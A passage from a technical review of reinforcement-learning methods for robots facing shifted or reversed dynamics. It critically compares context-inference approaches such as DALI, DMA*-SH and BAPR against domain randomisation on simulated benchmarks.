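- Observations contain Gaussian noise, and steps far apart in time are nearly independent.
- The agent explores enough for any two contexts to produce distinguishable trajectories, and no single step provides unlimited evidence.
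- The encoder can approximate any continuous function.

The second assumption is a Lipschitz condition:

$$\left\lVert P^c(s' \mid s,a) - P^{c'}(s' \mid s,a)\right\rVert_1 \le L\left\lVert c-c'\right\rVert_2$$

Gravity and string length can satisfy the condition if the dynamics contain some randomness. Without randomness, even a tiny change in gravity moves all the probability to a different next state, so the condition fails even if the physics is smooth. The theorem also excludes actuator inversion, because a motor's direction, either forwards or backwards, is not a continuous context. A gain that varies smoothly from −1 to 1 could meet the conditions, but the best action would still reverse when the gain crosses zero. The theorem covers only what the encoder can infer, not how well the policy uses it.

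A second part of the theorem says that DALI's memory holds at least as much information about the context as Dreamer's, minus an error that shrinks as the window grows. The proof of this part is less convincing. It treats $\hat{c}_t$ as the memory's only source of information about the context. Uncertainty about the context must then be at least as great given the memory as given $\hat{c}_t$, but the proof uses the opposite inequality.

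The argument that Dreamer's memory loses a fixed share of this information is also weak. The proof establishes a positive loss only if the context contains more information than the memory can hold, and two numbers such as gravity and string length are unlikely to fill a memory of 512 units. The theorem is a reason to expect short windows to be informative, but it does not show that Dreamer needs a separate encoder.

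### Large percentage gains from low scores

Röder and colleagues tested DALI on Ball-in-Cup and Walker, with 100 training contexts and ten seeds per method. In both tasks, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 at test. String length in Ball-in-Cup ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 at test. Actuator strength in Walker ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 at test.

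The table gives extrapolation scores. DALI uses shallow integration throughout, with the cross-modal loss on Ball-in-Cup and without it on Walker. The scores for Dreamer with domain randomisation are calculated from the reported percentage gains.

| Task and observations | Dreamer, randomised | True context, shallow | True context, deep | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
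| Ball-in-Cup, pixels | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, features | 0.751 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |

On Ball-in-Cup, DALI outscored Dreamer by 0.174 (87.9 per cent) from features and by 0.134 (96.4 per cent) from pixels. DALI's scores were still low, at 39 and 29 per cent of its scores inside the training range. Its probability of improvement over Dreamer was only moderately above 60 per cent.

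On Walker, with features as input, DALI's gain was 4.0 per cent, or 0.030. With pixels as input, the shallow model with the true context scored highest, at 0.777 against DALI's 0.758. Inside the training ranges, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the two tasks.

When one Ball-in-Cup parameter was in range and the other was not, DALI scored 0.683 from features, slightly more than the deep true-context model's 0.670. From pixels, the true-context model scored higher, with 0.625 to DALI's 0.603.

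Another test used Quadruped, a four-legged robot with 56 observed values and 12 actuators. When the agents worked from features and were tested outside the training range, deep DALI with the cross-modal loss scored 0.389, shallow DALI without it scored 0.326, and Dreamer scored 0.220. The better of the two models given the true context, which used shallow integration, scored 0.317.

A different version of DALI was therefore best on each of the three tasks. The cross-modal loss helped on Ball-in-Cup in every test but usually hurt on Walker. A designer who must choose a version in advance may get a smaller gain than the best results suggest.

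### Does the true context cause overfitting?

Röder and colleagues suggest that DALI can beat models given the true context because those models overfit to the training contexts. If the models had simply memorised the 100 training values, they should also have struggled with new values inside the same ranges, but on Ball-in-Cup every method scored at least 0.92 on these new values.

Unfamiliar input values are a more likely problem, as they probably were for the true-context agent in Gran Turismo. Here, gravity went up to 14.7 in training and 19.6 in the tests. An inferred context might avoid this problem if the encoder maps strong gravity to codes that it also produced during training.

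Prasanna and colleagues' Walker results give some support to this account. With feature observations and both parameters varied, cRSSM led the hidden-context agent outside the training range by 0.447 to 0.401 after 100,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, the hidden-context agent led there by 0.764 to 0.677, although cRSSM still led inside the range. Longer training may have taught the model to use the context in ways that work only for familiar values. The scores at the two training lengths are measured against different specialists, so only the change in ranking is comparable.

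*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison. Its encoder compresses a short clip of exploratory interaction into a single code for a world model that predicts image features. The agent plans with this model instead of training a policy. It collects the clip before the task begins, so the test is not strictly zero-shot. The table shows planning success on 75 tasks per environment, with new parameter values.

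| Environment | Hidden parameters | No context | Inferred code | True parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block's centre of mass | 53.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| Reacher | Joint damping | 52.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| BeerPong | Energy lost when a ball bounces | 44.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| FetchSlide | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

The true parameters gave better results in three environments, though the difference in Push-T was only two tasks. Luo and colleagues then moved one of Reacher's damping values outside its training range. The accuracy of the model with the true parameters dropped sharply on both sides of the range, while the model with the inferred code remained much more stable. Unfamiliar inputs would produce this pattern, but the test measured image prediction, not planning success or reward.

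The explanation does not fit every result. On Walker from pixels, the shallow true-context model did best outside the range, with the same unfamiliar gravity values. On Ball-in-Cup, both true-context models still beat Dreamer without context, so the true values were less useful than DALI's estimates but not harmful. Part of DALI's advantage may also come from its transformer, which processes recent history and which the true-context models lack.

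A more direct test would clip the true context to the training range before passing it to the model, so that a gravity of 19.6 became 14.7. If scores then rose, unfamiliar inputs would be the likely cause of the lower scores without clipping. Adding DALI's history encoder to a true-context model would separately test how much the extra memory helps.

### Changing one number in the inferred context

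Röder and colleagues also investigated what DALI's eight numbers represent. They took a situation from Ball-in-Cup, increased one of the numbers by its standard deviation, and let the world model continue from both versions. They repeated this 2,500 times for each number and trained a classifier to tell the altered trajectories from the originals. The sixth number had the most recognisable effect.

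They then examined trajectories in which the agent applied no force and the ball swung freely. After the increase in the sixth number, the ball swung through a smaller height range, and its speed peaked earlier and at a higher value. It also hung higher in the images. Röder and colleagues interpret these changes as the effect of a shorter string combined with stronger gravity.

One number might combine gravity and string length because the timing of a free swing depends only on their ratio, as in the Pendulum task. For small swings on a 0.3 m string, halving the string or doubling gravity shortens the period from about 1.1 to 0.78 seconds. Timing alone therefore cannot distinguish the two changes, but the ball's height can because it depends on the string's length.

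The paper's abstract refers to a dimension that encodes gravity, but the one found in the experiment affects apparent gravity and string length together. The classifier shows only that the change had a consistent effect, not that the effect was physically correct. Checking correctness would require running the simulator with a shorter string and stronger gravity and comparing the two trajectories.

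In Walker, increasing the third number had an effect similar to strengthening the actuators. The robot fell and stayed down in the original imagined trajectory, but stood up and walked on in the altered one. Both tasks used shallow integration, where the inferred context enters only at the start of an imagined trajectory. The differences were still visible after 40 steps or more, so Dreamer's memory can apparently preserve some context information for that long.

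### Rare conditions, unfamiliar coordinates and fixed recordings

A model may give too little weight to evidence about the context, even when that evidence is good. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, study models that are shown a collision between two objects and then predict another collision under the same physical rule. When some rules are much more common in training, a model may predict the outcome of a common rule even though the first collision points to a rare one.

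Their method, RIFT, keeps the evidence and the training frequency separate. For each known rule $e$, it calculates a cost $E_e$, which is low when the rule explains the observed motion well. It then chooses the rule with the lowest value of

$$E_e - \tau\log n_e$$

where $n_e$ is the number of training examples with that rule and $\tau$ sets how much frequency counts. Suppose one rule is 16 times as common as another. At $\tau = 1$, the rarer rule wins only if its cost is at least 2.77 lower. At $\tau = 0$, frequency has no effect. RIFT improved predictions for rare rules, but Xiao and colleagues did not use it to control an agent. For domain randomisation, the results suggest that a world model trained mostly on dry floors may continue to predict a dry floor after the robot starts to slip.

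The form of the observations can also limit a world model, even when the physics has not changed. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of model in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others. When the input was the agent's position and direction, prediction errors rose in the new rooms, especially for coordinates far from those in training. Errors were much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. A context encoder would not necessarily help here, because the rules of movement were the same in every room.

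When a world model learns only from fixed recordings, the agent cannot try its actions in the real environment, so the model cannot learn from the outcomes and correct its errors. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a contextual world model generalised to new tasks where DreamerV3 failed. One suggested cause of DreamerV3's failure is that the policy learns to exploit these uncorrected errors.

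## How the methods compare on gradual and discontinuous shifts

Few studies compare the main methods on both gradual and abrupt changes. The most complete comparison comes from Benad and colleagues, who tested eight agents on the non-overlapping and overlapping tasks of their Actuator Inversion Benchmark (AIB).

Seven of the agents use the same learning algorithm, SAC, with its standard settings. Amago-2 has its own. The agents differ mainly in what they know about the context:

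- **DR** (domain randomisation) receives only the current state.
- **Amago-2** also gets no context, but it has a recurrent memory of the episode.
- **Concat** receives the true context as extra inputs.
- **Decision Adapter** turns the true context into adapter weights with a hypernetwork.
- **DMA** (dynamic model alignment) infers a context code by learning to predict the next state, as CaDM does, and passes the code to the policy.
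- **DMA-Pearl** infers a probability distribution over codes, with a penalty for straying from a standard Gaussian.
- **DMA\*** is DMA with normalised inputs and outputs, and with part of the recent history hidden at random.
- **DMA\*-SH** adds one hypernetwork, trained only on prediction, that supplies adapter weights to the dynamics model, policy and critic.

The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for 14 of the 15 environments, of which nine are non-overlapping and five overlapping. "Outside" means that at least one continuous parameter is outside its training range.

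| Agent | Non-overlapping, training | Non-overlapping, outside | Overlapping, training | Overlapping, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Amago-2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Concat | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| DMA | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| DMA-Pearl | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| DMA\* | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
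| DMA\*-SH | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

On non-overlapping tasks outside the training range, DR performs far worse than every other agent. DMA\*-SH performs best, and its 95 per cent interval (0.72 to 0.74) does not overlap with the Decision Adapter's (0.67 to 0.71). On overlapping tasks, the best and worst agents differ by only 0.05, and most of the intervals overlap.

### Domain randomisation fails before the test begins

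DR scores low on non-overlapping tasks mainly because a memoryless policy has to hedge between modes that need opposite actions, not because it generalises poorly. Training on more contexts would not remove that conflict. Even in the contexts it trained on, DR scores only 0.44, while DMA\*-SH scores 0.84. Outside the training range, DR loses another 0.07 and DMA\*-SH loses 0.11, so DR has the smaller generalisation gap. Because the failure already appears in the training contexts, a designer can detect it with the cross-evaluation test, without held-out contexts.

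The pattern reverses for gradual shifts. On overlapping tasks, DR scores 0.79 in training, only 0.05 below DMA\*-SH, but both agents score about 0.25 lower outside the training range. No method avoids this drop. Some of it may come from conditions that are harder for any agent, such as weak motors under strong gravity. Distance from the training range affects scores much more than the choice among these eight agents.

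Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with varying gravity and actuator strength, is the clearest case where plain randomisation is enough. DR scored 798 out of 1,000 and DMA\*-SH scored 806, averaged over the training contexts and both test sets. The two agents given the true context scored slightly lower than DR, at 783 and 784. Prasanna and colleagues' Dreamer agent also did better without the context in one of their Walker tests, although that agent had a memory.

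The result does not extend to every overlapping task. WalkerGym also has a two-legged robot with varying gravity and actuator strength, but it comes from a different simulation library. DR scored 2,811 out of 5,000 on it, the Decision Adapter 3,321 and Amago-2 3,924. In BallInCup, Concat did best with 924 out of 1,000, compared with 862 for DR and 651 for Amago-2. Extra information can still help training find a good policy even when one policy could do well everywhere.

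### What memory alone recovers

Amago-2 is the most informative comparison for DR, because neither agent receives a context or has a separate module for estimating one. On non-overlapping tasks outside the training range, Amago-2 closes 72 per cent of the gap between DR and DMA\*-SH:

$$\frac{0.63 - 0.37}{0.73 - 0.37} = 0.72$$

In the training contexts, adding memory to the DR policy closes 85 per cent of the gap between DR and DMA\*-SH. Most of DMA\*-SH's advantage over DR is therefore due to the DR policy's lack of memory. Someone who already randomises the dynamics and uses a recurrent policy, as Peng and colleagues did for their robot arm, should expect a much smaller gain from switching to DMA\*-SH.

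The 72 per cent figure still does not isolate the effect of memory, because Amago-2 also uses a different learning algorithm and, as Benad and colleagues note, a substantially larger network than the SAC agents. A fairer test would add a recurrent memory to the SAC agent used for DR and keep its network close in size to the others.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. In Cartpole, Amago-2 scored 639 out of 1,000 over the three sets of contexts, compared with 644 for DR and 967 for DMA\*-SH. Amago-2's memory gave it no visible benefit in this task. In the two Reacher tasks with reversed motors, Amago-2 scored slightly higher than DMA\*-SH (914 against 898 in the easy version, and 853 against 805 in the hard one). Cartpole alone accounts for about half of DMA\*-SH's lead over Amago-2 across all nine non-overlapping tasks.

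### Inferring the context can beat being told it

Outside the training range on non-overlapping tasks, DMA\*-SH scores 0.09 higher than Concat and 0.04 higher than the Decision Adapter, even though only those two agents receive the true context.

Concat's losses come mostly from a few tasks. In ODE, its score falls from 180 out of 200 in the training contexts to 126 outside their range, while the Decision Adapter falls only from 183 to 172 and DMA\*-SH from 183 to 173. In Cartpole, Concat drops from 929 to 731 and DMA\*-SH from 972 to 958. Concat's policy receives coefficients and pole lengths larger or smaller than any it trained on, and it seems to respond badly to them, as other context-aware agents did in Gran Turismo. The Decision Adapter receives the same unfamiliar values in ODE but its score falls much less, so how the network uses the context also matters.

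Benad and colleagues also ran versions of ODE with one to six coefficients. Concat performed poorly on held-out contexts both inside and outside the training range, while DMA\*-SH performed much better with the extra coefficients.

On non-overlapping tasks outside the training range, DMA scores 0.61. Adding normalisation and masking (DMA\*) raises the score to 0.68, and adding the shared hypernetwork (DMA\*-SH) raises it to 0.73. Normalisation and masking are simpler than the hypernetwork and contribute slightly more, so a designer with a DMA-style agent could try them first.

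### Why the headline figure changed from 111.8 to 58.1 per cent

The first version of the study gave DMA\*-SH's advantage over DR as 111.8 per cent. The later version gives 58.1 per cent. DMA\*-SH did not get worse between the two. The figures average over different sets of tasks, as the full results outside the training range make clear:

| Tasks | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 111.8% (6 tasks) | 97.3% (9 tasks) |
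| Overlapping | 7.3% (5 tasks) | 7.3% (5 tasks) |
| All | 53.5% (11 tasks) | 58.1% (14 tasks) |

The first headline figure covers only the non-overlapping tasks, while the later one covers all tasks. The advantage across all tasks rose from 53.5 to 58.1 per cent, because the three new tasks are all non-overlapping. The advantage on non-overlapping tasks fell from 111.8 to 97.3 per cent, because domain randomisation does less badly on the new tasks than on the old ones.

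The new tasks swap two control channels instead of reversing them. DR found this easier, scoring 50 out of 100 in DI-Perm and 16 in DI over all three sets of contexts. This may be because swapping $a_x$ and $a_y$ leaves their sum $a_x + a_y$ unchanged and reverses only the difference $a_x - a_y$. In DI-Perm, a push of $(0.5, 0.5)$ therefore has the same effect in both modes, while $(0.5, -0.5)$ has the opposite effect, so a memoryless policy can still control movement along one diagonal. In DI, where both motors run backwards, it cannot rely on either diagonal.

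The figure of 58.1 per cent also depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happens to contain. If the two kinds had equal weight, the same scores would give an advantage of about 43 per cent:

$$\frac{0.73 + 0.59}{0.37 + 0.55} - 1 = 0.43$$

The gain a designer can expect on a particular robot depends on the type of shift. It is closer to 7 per cent (0.04 points) for a gradual shift and closer to 97 per cent (0.36 points) for a reversed motor, so a designer cannot predict it from a single average.

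The published percentages match ratios of scores rounded to two decimals, so their decimal places are not meaningful. Given the rounding, 58.1 per cent could be anything from about 55 to 61. Benad and colleagues do average the scores before calculating the percentage, which avoids the distortion caused by averaging percentage gains.

### Does a Gaussian prior prevent an agent from separating two modes?

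Benad and colleagues also tried VariBAD, whose estimate of the context starts each episode as a standard Gaussian. VariBAD did about as well as the other methods on DI-Friction but much worse on DI, the version with reversible motors, and it performed poorly on ODE. They tried two weights for the Gaussian penalty and allowed it more training steps than the SAC agents, but saw no improvement after 200,000 steps. They then left VariBAD out of the main comparison.

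Their explanation is that a Gaussian has a single peak, while a motor's direction needs two well-separated codes. A one-dimensional example shows the pressure this creates. Suppose the encoder gives normal motors a code centred on $\mu$ and reversed motors a code centred on $-\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty for differing from a standard Gaussian is

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

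If the policy acts on the sign of a code sampled from this distribution, clearer codes cost more:

| $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Penalty | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.003% |

A wrong motor direction does far more harm than a slightly wrong mass, so the same penalty can be harmless on DI-Friction but damaging on DI.

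However, the penalty only discourages separate codes, and a wrong sign causes large prediction errors, which push the encoder strongly towards separating them. Two features of VariBAD further weaken the explanation. Its policy receives the mean and spread of the distribution, so it could tell the modes apart by their means even when the distributions overlap. And after the start of an episode, the penalty compares each new distribution with the previous one, so once the encoder has settled on a direction, keeping it adds little to the penalty.

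DMA-Pearl is a better test, because its penalty is always measured against the standard Gaussian and the agent otherwise resembles DMA. Benad and colleagues call it uncompetitive on non-overlapping tasks and blame the prior. Outside the training range, it scored 0.08 less than DMA\*-SH on those tasks, but it scored higher than plain DMA, which has no such prior (0.65 against 0.61). Over the three sets of contexts combined, it scored higher than DMA on six of the nine non-overlapping tasks, lower on two and the same on one. On overlapping tasks outside the range, it had the highest score, 0.60, though this was only 0.01 above DMA\*-SH.

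These results suggest that an agent with a Gaussian prior can perform reasonably well under actuator inversion, at least at the penalty weight used for DMA-Pearl. VariBAD's failure may have other causes. For example, it learns with PPO instead of SAC, although PPO was good enough for DI-Friction. Replacing VariBAD's Gaussian prior with a two-peaked one, and changing nothing else, would directly test whether the Gaussian prior causes the failure.

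### How much weight the comparison can bear

The researchers who designed the benchmark also designed the winning method, and no independent group appears to have rerun the comparison. With ten training runs per method, lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the large differences, but the researchers' choices could still have favoured one method.

Benad and colleagues chose DMA\*-SH's masking, normalisation and history length by comparing options on six of the benchmark's environments, using scores that included both test sets. This gives DMA\*-SH some benefit from the test contexts, which a strict zero-shot protocol would rule out. They tuned the baselines less, though they did choose DMA-Pearl's penalty weight and Amago-2's type of memory by experiment. They did no extra tuning of SAC for any agent.

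Three of those six environments (DI, ODE and Cartpole) are non-overlapping, so the other six non-overlapping tasks were not used in tuning. The averages below cover all three sets of contexts.

| Agent | Three tasks used for tuning | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Amago-2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.87 | 0.77 |

DMA\*-SH's lead over Amago-2, a large recurrent agent, shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02 on the tasks not used for tuning. Its lead over the Decision Adapter stays about the same, so tuning is probably not the main reason for the change. Amago-2 does badly on DI and Cartpole, and DMA\*-SH ranks above it mostly because of a few tasks. In contrast, every alternative beats DR by a wide margin in both groups of tasks.

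Network size also makes the methods harder to rank. DMA\*-SH has 4.1 per cent more parameters than the Decision Adapter and 9.5 per cent more than DMA, but these differences are too small to explain much. Amago-2 is much larger than any of them, and its results also depend on how it was run. Its WalkerGym score rose from 2,820 in the first version of the study to 3,924 in the later one, while the other seven agents' scores stayed the same.

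All the tasks are small simulations in which the agent observes positions and speeds directly. Each has at most one hidden switch, and both of the switch's settings occur in training. The benchmark does not show how the methods would rank on a real robot with delays, camera images and several unknown switches.

The closest independent evidence comes from Attri's experiments in *ActionShift*, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up, pushes, pulls or stacks cubes. The hidden context is how the arm's controller interprets commands. Command channels may be swapped, reversed or rescaled, and a command may specify either a movement or a target position. The policies learned under one fixed interpretation, and their weights were frozen after training.

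Under one set of hidden interpretations, the picking policy succeeded in every episode when given the correct interpretation and in none without it. The pushing policy's success rate fell from 100 to 0.3 per cent. These results confirm that changing the action mapping severely degrades performance, but they provide little evidence about domain randomisation because the policies had never trained on varied mappings.

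Attri also found that inferring the mapping can be much harder than AIB suggests. A network trained in the style of UP-OSI to identify the mapping from ordinary movements got the order of the channels right 29 per cent of the time and the signs right no more often than chance. The arm never succeeded using this network's estimates, and it succeeded in at most 2 of 200 episodes with a recurrent version. In AIB, by contrast, DMA\*-SH's code held nearly all the information about motor direction after training in Cartpole and the hard version of Reacher.

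Several differences could explain this. ActionShift hides multiple properties at once instead of a single switch, and its identification networks never trained on the exact combinations in the test. Its policies were also frozen before identification began, so they could not learn to tolerate errors in the estimate.

Knowing the possible mappings in advance helped far more than learning did. When Attri gave the system a list of nine candidate mappings and let it make a few test movements, the picking policy succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time. When the system knew only which properties could change and what values they could take, the rate was 45.8 per cent, rising to 71.5 per cent when it also used readings from the gripper's fingers. If an engineer can list the likely wiring or configuration faults in advance, checking the robot's movements against that list may therefore be more reliable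 than training a network to infer the fault.

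## Changes of a kind never trained on, and changes mid-episode

In the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, agents train with both motor directions, and the direction stays fixed for a whole episode. A real robot may face kinds of change it never trained on, and its dynamics may change mid-episode. For example, a technician can swap two plugs on a robot that has trained only with reversed motors, and a motor can fail mid-stride.

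### Why a wider training range does not cover a new mode

If training covers masses up to 1.5 kg, a mass of 1.7 kg is a known distance outside the range, and the robot will probably move much as it did at 1.5 kg. Swapping two motors, however, is not a measurable distance from reversing one. For this reason, Prasanna and colleagues called generalisation to unseen discrete values "not well-defined". Training on more masses does not prepare the robot for swapped motors either, because changing the mass never changes which motor responds to which command.

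Suppose a policy must apply a force $(u_1, u_2)$ to push a point mass across a plane. Training covered every combination of normal and reversed motors, so the agent has learned four ways to send the command. At test time, the two channels are swapped.

| Command sent | Resulting push | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $(u_1, u_2)$ | $(u_2, u_1)$ | Correct along one diagonal, backwards along the other |
| $(-u_1, -u_2)$ | $(-u_2, -u_1)$ | The same, with the diagonals exchanged |
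| $(u_1, -u_2)$ | $(-u_2, u_1)$ | Always at a right angle to the intended push |
| $(-u_1, u_2)$ | $(u_2, -u_1)$ | Always at a right angle, the other way |

Blending the four responses does not help. Any blend multiplies the two components by some factors $d_1$ and $d_2$. If the intended pushes have independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(d_2 u_2 - u_1)^2 + (d_1 u_1 - u_2)^2\right] = 2 + d_1^2 + d_2^2$$

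The error is lowest when both factors are zero, so the best blend sends nothing. Each of the four learned responses has twice that minimum error.

A more flexible network does not solve the problem by itself. Benad and colleagues prove that a hypernetwork can produce exactly the right weights for any finite set of channel swaps if it receives the mode as a label. But training shapes the hypernetwork's output only for labels that occur during training. Their experiments include no unseen mode, so they do not show how DMA\*-SH would handle one. The closest evidence in earlier sections is discouraging, because agents that Beukman and colleagues trained only on positive ODE coefficients did badly on negative ones.

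### Composing known changes

An agent has a better chance if it treats a mode as a combination of simpler parts. For the point mass, every swap or reversal is a matrix $B$ that turns the command into a push. The agent can measure it with two small test commands. If $(0.1, 0)$ produces a push of $(0, 0.1)$, the first column of $B$ is $(0, 1)$, and a second test gives the other column. The agent then sends

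$$a = B^{-1}u$$

This works for a swap that never occurred in training, and for a swap combined with a reversal. Six motors allow 46,080 combinations of swaps and reversals, but $B$ has only 36 entries, and without noise, six independent test commands are enough to determine them.

The method needs a policy that outputs the intended push, and a way to observe what each command did. Observing this is much harder on a walking robot, where a motor's effect depends on the robot's pose and on which feet touch the ground. The method also cannot correct for a dead motor, and may only partly correct for a weakened one. If a motor has lost half its strength, a push of 0.8 requires a command of 1.6, but if commands are limited to 1, the motor can deliver only 0.5.

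A neural network might learn to compose changes without an explicit matrix, but this has to be tested. For example, one could train an agent with each of two motors reversed separately, then test it with both reversed.

### A benchmark of undeclared controller conventions

ActionShift, the set of robot-arm tasks by Attri, includes a test on new combinations. Besides the command mappings described earlier, the benchmark can hide the reference frame, the delay and the gripper convention. A software layer between the policy and the simulator applies the hidden convention, while the physics stays the same. If the policy assumes the wrong convention, the software reports no error and the robot, in Attri's words, "acts confidently and wrongly".

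The table gives success rates for picking up a cube. The "new" conventions have no overlap with those used to train the identification networks.

| Information available | Familiar conventions | New conventions |
|---|---|---|
| True convention | 100% | 99.5% |
| List of nine candidates, six test movements | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| List of nine candidates, no test movements | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

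The system compares the arm's movements with each candidate on a list, and it could hardly have scored so highly on new conventions unless the list contained them. The high scores therefore do not show that a network learned to generalise. When the system had only the possible values of each property, performance collapsed on the new combinations because the arm's movements did not reveal the scale of the commands. Attri gives a similar reason for the failure of the learned identifiers: six test pulses reveal at most six directions of a twelve-dimensional mapping, which is enough to choose among nine candidates but not to estimate the whole mapping.

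In the first version of the benchmark, the reference frames of the robot's base and tool coincided, so confusing them had no effect. The second version includes the tool's rotation, and its picking and pushing policies always succeeded with the correct frame and never with the wrong one. Identifying the frame from a list restored success to between 90.0 and 99.7 per cent. The method that infers each property separately cannot represent the frame error, because a rotation mixes several channels.

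Delay is a different kind of problem because identifying it is not enough. Even when given the true convention, the picking policy succeeded in only 2.7 per cent of episodes with a delay of two to four steps, and the pushing policy in 15.3 per cent. Attri then trained new policies with random delays and gave them their last four commands as extra inputs. With the true convention, the new picking policy succeeded in 52.8 per cent of episodes and the new pushing policy in 41.5 per cent.

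The basic finding, that a wrong convention ruins a competent policy, is credible because the effect is very large and also appeared in a policy trained by imitating demonstrations, whose success rate fell from about 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The finer comparisons are less trustworthy because the study is a single-author preprint with four simulated tasks, and most scores come from 600 episodes that cover only two hidden conventions. The narrow confidence intervals are therefore a poor guide to how results would vary across other conventions. The failure of the identifiers shows only that those particular networks and training data were inadequate.

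### When the context window spans a change

Contextual reinforcement learning usually treats the context as static, as Biedenkapp points out, but the context can change during an episode, for example when a limb fails. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt from their recent history, describes the difficulty as a loss of validity, meaning that evidence from before the change may no longer support the same action.

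On its larger robot tasks, DMA\*-SH infers the context from a window of 128 steps. If the dynamics change mid-episode, the window still contains transitions from the old dynamics, which are no longer relevant. New transitions make up half the window after 64 steps and all of it after 128, or after 1.3 and 2.6 seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second.

The encoder also receives only a random fifth of the window, about 25 transitions, in shuffled order. Ten steps after a change, this sample has about a 10 per cent chance of containing no transitions from after the change. Shuffling removes most of the evidence about which transitions came last, so a window that is half normal and half reversed can look the same whether the motor has just failed or just recovered.

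Suppose an agent normally closes 5 per cent of its distance to a target at each step, and its motor then reverses. If it scales its actions by the average motor sign in the window, it moves away from the target for 64 steps, and the distance grows about fivefold. The next 64 steps only bring it back to where it was when the motor reversed. A real encoder may do better or worse, because every window in its training came from a single context and it was never trained on a mixture.

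A shorter window reduces the delay but averages out less noise. Benad and colleagues found that window length made only a modest difference above a certain minimum, but their contexts never changed within an episode, so the data in a long window never went out of date. With a half-second window, RMA adapted to parameters that changed about once a second.

### Detecting a change with a memory that fades

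Another option is a filter that keeps a running probability for each possible mode, but it has to allow for the mode to change. Suppose each transition favours the true mode by 2.4 units of log-odds. A filter that assumes a constant mode accumulates 600 units in 250 steps. If the mode then changes, the filter needs about 250 more steps before it favours the new one.

*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) used a filter that assumes a 0.2 per cent chance of a change at every step and gradually discounts old evidence. With four modes, a new mode therefore starts only about 7.2 units behind, however long the old one lasted, and catches up in three steps at 2.4 units per transition.

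They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors. Each of four modes reversed a different set of three motors, and the mode could change every 250 steps. The controller works as follows:

1. A policy, fine-tuned in one reference mode, chooses a command.
2. The controller changes the command's signs to suit the mode that currently seems most likely.
3. After the step, five networks estimate from the old and new states what signal the motors received.
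4. The filter compares this estimate with the signal that each mode would have produced, and updates the probabilities.

The filter identified the mode correctly 98.55 per cent of the time, with a median delay of three steps after a change. BAPR's average return was 3,297, compared with 2,287 for SAC and 2,046 for ESCP, a recurrent method designed for sudden changes. BAPR beat SAC in seven of ten training runs. The 95 per cent interval for its average gain over SAC was wide, from 392 to 1,628, and the study failed the stricter test of consistency that Zhang and colleagues had registered in advance.

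BAPR also had more information than its competitors. Its designers supplied the four possible modes and trained the estimator on labelled examples of them. In a fairer comparison on Reacher, where a SAC policy received the same mode probabilities, correcting the command still raised the return by 7.64 (95 per cent interval 5.32 to 9.97). In a further test with swapped channels, the gain was 4.67.

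These results strongly support explicit detection when an engineer can list the modes, but they do not extend to unlisted modes. The filter's probabilities always add up to one, so in an unlisted mode it can assign nearly all the probability to the closest listed mode, even if that mode fits poorly. However, a wrong guess about an idle motor's direction does no harm until the policy uses that motor.

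### Motor faults in robot hands and legs

Many real faults change more than the sign or order of the commands. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 16-joint robot hand that rotates an object. Partway through an episode, one joint could freeze, lose part of its range, miss commands, respond weakly, respond late or move to an offset position.

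Their controller keeps a policy trained on the healthy hand and adds limited corrections from a second, recurrent policy. The second policy's inputs include the gap between each joint's target and measured position, and how that gap is changing. These inputs provide direct evidence of a fault, but they don't include the fault's label or starting time.

Training concentrates on the faults that the policy handles worst. If $\bar{s}_k$ is the recent success rate under fault $k$, averaged over the four fingers, the probability of sampling that fault is

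$$w_k = \frac{1 - \bar{s}_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}(1 - \bar{s}_j)}$$

With success rates of 90 per cent for five faults and 50 per cent for the sixth, the sixth accounts for half of the faulty training episodes.

Deng and colleagues report that the corrections can improve on the healthy policy's performance in simulation, and they also ran the controller on a real hand. In both settings, software created the faults by altering the target positions. A "locked" joint's target stopped changing, which is a milder fault than a jammed gear. All six kinds of fault occurred in training, and only one joint failed at a time, so the experiments test the response to sudden faults more than to unfamiliar ones.

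Research on legged robots has a similar limit. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that later studies cover more joints, severities and types of failure but still choose the failures in advance, and that most consider only walking. On a robot with an arm, a weak leg motor also affects where the arm can reach and how steadily it can work.

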